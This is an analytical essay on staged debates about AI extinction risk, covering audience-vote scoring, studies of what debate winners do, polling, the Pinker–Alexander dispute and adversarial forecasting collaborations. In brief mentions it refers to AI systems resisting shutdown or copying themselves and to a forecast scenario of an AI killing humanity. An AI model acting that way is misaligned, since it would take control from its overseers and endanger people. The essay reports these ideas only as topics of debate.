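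Then there is the question of who replied. If the replies were a random sample of the audience, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of replies. For a result of 64 per cent, that is 4.2 points with 500 replies and 2.1 points with 2,000. The 3-point swing could easily be chance in the first case and would be just outside the margin in the second. (The margin would be smaller still if 2,000 replies were most of the audience.)

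Selective reply is a bigger worry, because collecting more replies doesn't fix it. Suppose nobody in the hall changed their mind, but 40 per cent of the Against side's supporters answered the email and only 35 per cent of the For side's did. The second vote would be 64 to 36, the same as the official result. That gap in reply rates could arise if people who thought LeCun and Mitchell had done well were slightly keener to answer. The rise from 61 to 64 per cent between the two counts may mean that early repliers differed from late ones, although it could be chance if the early count was small.

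The Soho Forum has a better procedure. Its voting app counts only people who vote both times, as its director, Gene Epstein, explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. Epstein also treats any win by less than 5 points as a dead heat, which covers 14 of the Forum's first 60 debates. If he means the gap between the two sides' swings, Toronto's 6-point gap was barely over his threshold. Toronto also lacked his check that the same people had voted twice. He is cautious partly because supporters can game the vote by pretending at first to disagree with their own side. Before one December debate, the Against side proposed this in its newsletter. It then won by 2.43 points, and the Forum lists the result as "open to question".

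Jane Street's vote has a similar gap. The two sides had 85 votes between them before the debate and 65 afterwards (or 85 and 65 per cent, if the figures are percentages). Hanson won because he lost fewer supporters than Yudkowsky. The missing voters seem to have become undecided, which is unusual, since fewer people are normally undecided after a debate than before it. If some had left or not voted the second time, there would be no way to tell who won, because 20 votes are missing and the two sides' losses differed by only 6.

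### Does the scoring rule favour unpopular positions?

In all four AI votes, the side that started behind won. In New York and San Francisco that was the side more critical of AI, while in Toronto and at Jane Street it was the side less worried about superintelligence. So the votes show no general shift towards or away from worry about AI, but they fit an old complaint that the scoring favours the side that starts behind.

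In *Why Refuse To Debate*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson looked at 27 debates from a single organiser and found that the initially less popular side almost always gained. He guessed that people find a view more plausible when it gets half the time at a long, prominent event. He concluded that anyone whose side is ahead should avoid debating if they can refuse without the public holding it against them.

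Caplan made the point more bluntly on Econlib, saying that you cannot lose if you defend a position that nobody holds at the start. He had seen something like this in an earlier debate with Hanson, when his own support fell from 42 to 25 and Hanson's rose from 10 to 20. Caplan was writing after winning a debate on immigration, but he still called the voting deeply flawed. He suspected that the other way to win was to find arguments that were new to the audience and immediately appealing, whether or not they were sound.

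Drutman's larger set of debates supports Hanson on science and technology. Unpopular positions tended to gain overall, and the effect was strongest on those subjects. On politics and economics, a popular position was about as likely to gain as an unpopular one. AI was hardly a party issue in 2016 or 2023, so it probably belonged with science and technology.

The rule still has some merit. *Winning a Debate*, an online analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared U.S. debates, used records of how many people moved between each pair of positions. Most sides began with between 20 and 50 per cent, and within that range starting behind gave no obvious advantage. Starting far ahead seemed to be a disadvantage, as the Against side won six of the seven debates in which the For side started with 60 per cent or more. A statistical test on the 11 debates that started at 55 per cent or more gave a probability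 of 0.42 per cent that chance alone would make them differ so much from the rest. The author warns against giving this result much weight, since he chose the cut-off after looking at the data. Toronto's 67 per cent would fall in that extreme group, although the figure is somewhat inflated because it leaves no room for undecided voters.

In six of the 88 debates, the official winner persuaded a smaller proportion of both the undecided and the other side than the loser did. One was a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. The For side won over 39 per cent of the undecided and 44 per cent of its opponents, while the Against side won over 33 and 26 per cent. But the Against side rose by 10 points and won the debate, while the For side fell by 1, because the Against side had more than twice as many opponents to convert.

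Scoring by these proportions would have given that debate to the For side, but under that rule sides that start with half the vote or more nearly always win. Counting only the final vote is worse, since it mostly measures what people thought when they arrived. Measuring the swing is a reasonable compromise for entertainment, but a narrow win by the less popular side is not evidence that it had better arguments.

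A reader at Overcoming Bias defended the rule by arguing that if a view deserves its 90 per cent support, its defenders ought to convert nine people for every one they lose. But if they lost 2 per cent of the audience, they would have to win over 18 per cent, and only 10 per cent is available to convert. A weaker standard is easier to accept, which is that defenders of a well-supported view should at least replace the people they lose. The For side in Toronto fell slightly short of that standard, if we trust the count.

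None of these rules detects someone who becomes less certain without changing sides. Rosenkranz told Drutman that people who had voted the same way twice often said they were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would detect a change in certainty. Another reader at Overcoming Bias suggested asking again a week or a month later, since people may be more confused than persuaded right after a debate. None of the AI debates seems to have had such a follow-up.

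### What the winners do differently

Two studies have used the New York series to look for patterns in who wins. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), Zhang, Kumar and colleagues studied 108 debates held between 2006 and 2015. They treated the 20 words that most distinguished each side's opening statements from the other's as that side's talking points. They then tracked how often speakers returned to those words during the discussion, and how often they took up new words their opponents had introduced.

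Eventual winners took up more of their opponents' new points than losers did. Annotators checked a sample of 50 points that one side had taken up from the other, and found that the side taking them up had challenged 26 and supported 7. Most of the remaining 17 were not a single idea shared by both sides. Winners also seemed to move away from their own opening points slightly more than losers did, but that difference was not statistically significant.

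Zhang and colleagues then tried to predict the winner from these patterns. Excluding three ties, the For side had won 52 debates and the Against side 53, so guessing would be right about half the time. The model was right 63 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent when it used only the most useful features. That is about 68 of the 105 debates, roughly 15 more than guessing would get right. Predictions based on counts of laughter and applause were right 60 per cent of the time.

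In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) examined whether the content of arguments matters as well as their style, using 118 debates that included nearly all of the earlier ones. Their model assumed that some topics are inherently stronger for one side, as the execution of innocent people is for opponents of the death penalty, and inferred which topics were strong from the debates' outcomes and the speakers' language. Content and style together predicted 74 per cent of winners, against 66 per cent for style alone. Winners used strong topics in 59.5 per cent of their arguments and losers in 54.5 per cent. That gap is small, and measuring strength partly by who won is somewhat circular. But people who didn't know the results also rated more of the winners' topics as strong, 44.4 per cent against 30.1 per cent for the losers.

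"Strong" here means persuasive to an audience, not necessarily true. Both studies also measure success by the official winner. Zhang and colleagues say that voting before and after a debate separates its effect from the audience's prior leaning. If Hanson is right, it does so only partly, and what looks like a strong topic may sometimes just be an argument for an unpopular position that the audience hadn't heard before.

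The studies suggest that in a debate on AI, answering the other side is more likely to succeed than repeating one's own points, but they cannot explain a particular result. One commenter on the Toronto debate thought that Bengio and Tegmark had missed chances to answer Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. That would fit the pattern, but anyone who knows who lost can find missed chances in the recording. It is also unclear whether answering opponents helps a team win, since a team with better arguments may find it easier to answer them.

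Experiments can separate some of the influences on audience votes. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) had AI systems debate each other and then swap sides, so that neither benefited from having the easier one. Three people watched each debate and voted before and after. When both systems argued reasonably well, the voters' own beliefs about the motion mattered more than the debating strategy. Three voters per debate is very few, but no stage organiser has tried the same control by having Bengio and LeCun swap sides.

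*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, including world championship debaters who had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. The main reason seems to be that the AI could produce more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. If the quantity of information can matter that much, a debate audience may be swayed by how much a speaker fits into the time as well as by how good the case is. However, the study tested conversations, whereas a speaker in Toronto had six minutes to open and two opponents who would reply.

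## What influence the debates had, and whether the format suits the question

The organisers have published little about how many people the debates reached. The Toronto debate sold out its hall, the London panel had a free live stream, and at least 144 people followed the New York debate from outside the hall, since that many voted in the online poll. Open to Debate also broadcasts on public radio, which reaches listeners who weren't looking for a debate on AI. None of the three organisers seems to have published a dated view count for its AI events, and even that would include people who left after a minute.

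Press coverage shows that a writer or editor found an event interesting, not that it changed anyone's mind. The New York event had the best press coverage, with a Vice reporter in the hall and an article in Scientific American. The Hub's Toronto transcripts came from the debate's own moderator, and much of the other commentary came from people who already followed AI closely, such as Gans and the hosts of MLST. The London panel seems to have had no press coverage. Fortune covered Intelligence Squared's 2026 evening with Hassabis, presumably because of him.

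A later citation by a minister or researcher would be better evidence of influence, because it would show that someone had used the debate. No official document citing any of the three events has turned up. Researchers do use the New York series, but as a collection of arguments to analyse. The debates that Zhang and colleagues studied end in 2015, before the AI debate.

| Evidence | London panel, 2023 | New York debate, 2016 | Toronto debate, 2023 |
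|---|---|---|---|
| Audience in the hall | No figure found | No figure found | Sold out |
| Audience elsewhere | Free live stream, no figure found | At least 144 online voters | Recording online, no figure found |
| Press and commentary | None found | Vice, Scientific American | The Hub, blogs and podcasts |
| Citation by policymakers | None found | None found | None found |
| Measured effect on public opinion | None found | None found | None found |

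### The reaction among people who work on AI safety

The best-documented reaction to any of these debates is Karl von Wendt's essay *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, along with the long arguments in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Von Wendt had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. When the early count went against them, he still thought their case was far stronger, so he looked for other explanations.

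He suggested that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the danger had made LeCun look moderate, so unsure listeners sided with him. He also thought the Against side benefited from familiar ideas, such as the claim that people always fear new technology, while few people have heard why a machine might resist being switched off. He advised future speakers to rebut the familiar ideas directly, explain early that an intelligent machine can have almost any goal, and stay polite. He added that pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, might work better.

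Commenters disputed much of this. One said Yudkowsky would be a terrible choice and preferred Stuart Russell. Another, a self-described sceptic about AI doom, pointed out that Tegmark had also relied on a simple historical trend, the growing deadliness of weapons from sticks to bombs. The sceptic thought Bengio was the best of the four because he concentrated on people misusing AI, but found Tegmark's repeated requests for probabilities annoying and the arguments on all sides shallow.

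A LessWrong reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but moved towards Bengio, mostly because the reader already knew and accepted LeCun and Mitchell's points. Von Wendt had treated unfamiliar arguments as a handicap, but they were the only ones that could change this reader's mind. That fits Caplan's suspicion that debaters win with arguments the audience hasn't heard before.

Another commenter thought the result mattered less than a mainstream audience now debating the subject. That may be right, but it is hard to credit the Toronto debate with this, because the heads of the leading AI companies had warned of extinction only weeks earlier. The discussion is also weak evidence about the public. Von Wendt, for example, counted himself among the 8 per cent who would not have been willing to change their minds.

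### Public opinion and the experiments

In April 2023, two months before the Toronto debate, a YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults found that 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that the figure was 36 per cent in a YouGov survey in late 2024. YouGov found that it rose again after March 2025. The lower figure a year and a half after the debate makes it harder to credit the debate with raising concern.

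Other events also make it impossible to isolate the debate's effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Someone who began to worry about AI that summer could have been reacting to any of these events.

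Even a successful debate would probably not show up in a national poll. If a million American adults watched and a tenth of them became concerned, that would be 100,000 people out of roughly 260 million, or 0.04 of a percentage point. The margin of error in the late 2024 survey, which had 1,110 respondents, was nearly 3 points.

The recent rise is also uneven, with concern going from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If AI is becoming a party issue, future debates on it may swing audiences less than the New York debate did, since Drutman found that audiences moved less on politics than on science.

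In September, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is much higher than YouGov's figures, but the questions differ, so the gap doesn't measure a change. People who are concerned about AI also don't necessarily treat it as a priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction therefore named AI as a top issue, compared with about one in 18 of the other voters, which is hardly a difference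 once rounding is allowed for.

Researchers have to control who hears an argument to find out whether it changes opinions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about AI's current harms. This is evidence against Mitchell's distraction argument as it applies to the public, but regulators and funders might still be distracted.

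*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the closest study of a live event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if AI companies continued largely unimpeded.

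Of about 180 people present, 89 gave answers to both surveys that the researchers could match. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, a move of one range among the seven they could choose from. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before moved most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

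This procedure is better than Toronto's because it tracks individuals and has them estimate a probability. But there was no comparison group, the speaker was an author of the study, and half of the audience is missing from the main result. Some people may also have felt they ought to agree with the persuasive guest they had just heard. Soares gained support without an opponent, while Bengio and Tegmark lost a little against two. This is consistent with rebuttals working, but the audiences and questions also differed.

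### Alexander's challenge to Pinker

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had called many predictions of AI doom preposterous, and Alexander thought Pinker should have to defend that view against someone who would push back.

Pinker declined, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that they force a complicated question into two sides and reward clever put-downs and displays of dominance, in front of an audience that is not a fair sample. He made these criticisms even though his side had won the only such debate he had done, the Munk Debate on human progress. He thought bets were useful, but only on predictions that people could check.

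The record supports some of these criticisms. The Toronto motion did not mention probability, and two thirds of the audience supported it before the debate began. The complaint about put-downs has less support, since the winners Zhang and colleagues studied tended to answer their opponents' points.

Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but wrote in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that finding it had never been his purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable, and he wanted to read it back to him on a stage and make him answer for it. He was defending debate as a way to hold public intellectuals to account. An awkward question is harder to ignore in front of an audience than in print, and Pinker's objections don't really address this use of debate.

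Alexander did much of this in writing. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it still has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just short of human ability. He compared Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 with what later models could do. The failures people discussed in 2022 included a failure to add one trophy to two. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been a famous open question in mathematics.

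Alexander has the stronger argument about progress, but it doesn't by itself show that a more intelligent system would harm anyone, and Pinker concentrated on that weakness. His November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the ending of AI 2027 in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted that 2027, the year its authors had thought most likely, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that their median estimates were later.

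Quillette, which published the reply, gives its reading time as 52 minutes. That is longer than the entire open discussion in Toronto, and it gave Pinker room to quote his opponents at length. But his reply came nearly seven weeks after Alexander's letter, whereas Tegmark answered LeCun's turbojet comparison while the audience still had it in mind. Staged debates also reach people who would never read two long essays, and anyone who comes to hear one side has to hear the other. One commenter on von Wendt's essay said that people find it harder to mock an opponent face to face, although Pinker recalls that Malcolm Gladwell opened their Munk Debate by calling his hair effeminate.

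There is no shortage of stages. Alexander says that podcasters and debating societies flooded him with offers to host before Pinker had even replied.

### Exchanges designed to find the disagreement

Some speakers have dropped the motion and the vote but still reply to each other directly. In August 2026 Yudkowsky met Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky proposed they take turns stating beliefs the other might reject, with the listener holding a hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky began with his belief that current human institutions cannot make superintelligence safe, and Irving indicated strong disagreement.

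They did not choose a subject to discuss in depth until after this survey. They then settled on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. The Toronto speakers, by contrast, had to argue over a fixed motion that they understood differently. The drawback of the conference format is that the audience must be able to follow two specialists on whatever topic they choose.

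Dwarkesh Patel expected a debate when he invited Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind onto his podcast in November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he says they agreed on much more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Erdil doubted that AI systems could speed up AI research enormously without much more computing power and data.

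Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that humans would probably lose control unless AI companies slowed down substantially. In a formal debate, he might have had to defend the stronger claim throughout. Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that listeners can check, which is close to what Pinker had asked for. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

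It helped that they started fairly close together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with people who were much further apart, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, just before the Toronto debate, they recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

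The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would most change their estimates of the risk by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the arguments were not the reason for their changes. Rosenberg and colleagues expected that finding out whether one of the best cruxes had happened would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

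Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

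Small changes of belief are not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that, among scholars who had worked with their academic opponents, about 34 per cent reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a joint study and look at the result, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that may or may not happen by 2100.

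If weeks of careful argument changed informed people's views so little, a two-hour debate is unlikely to change them more. The Harvard survey suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade, but they are also the least able to tell when a confident speaker is wrong. Theory rarely persuaded the sceptics in the forecasting project. They said they would change their estimates if METR or a similar group found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down.
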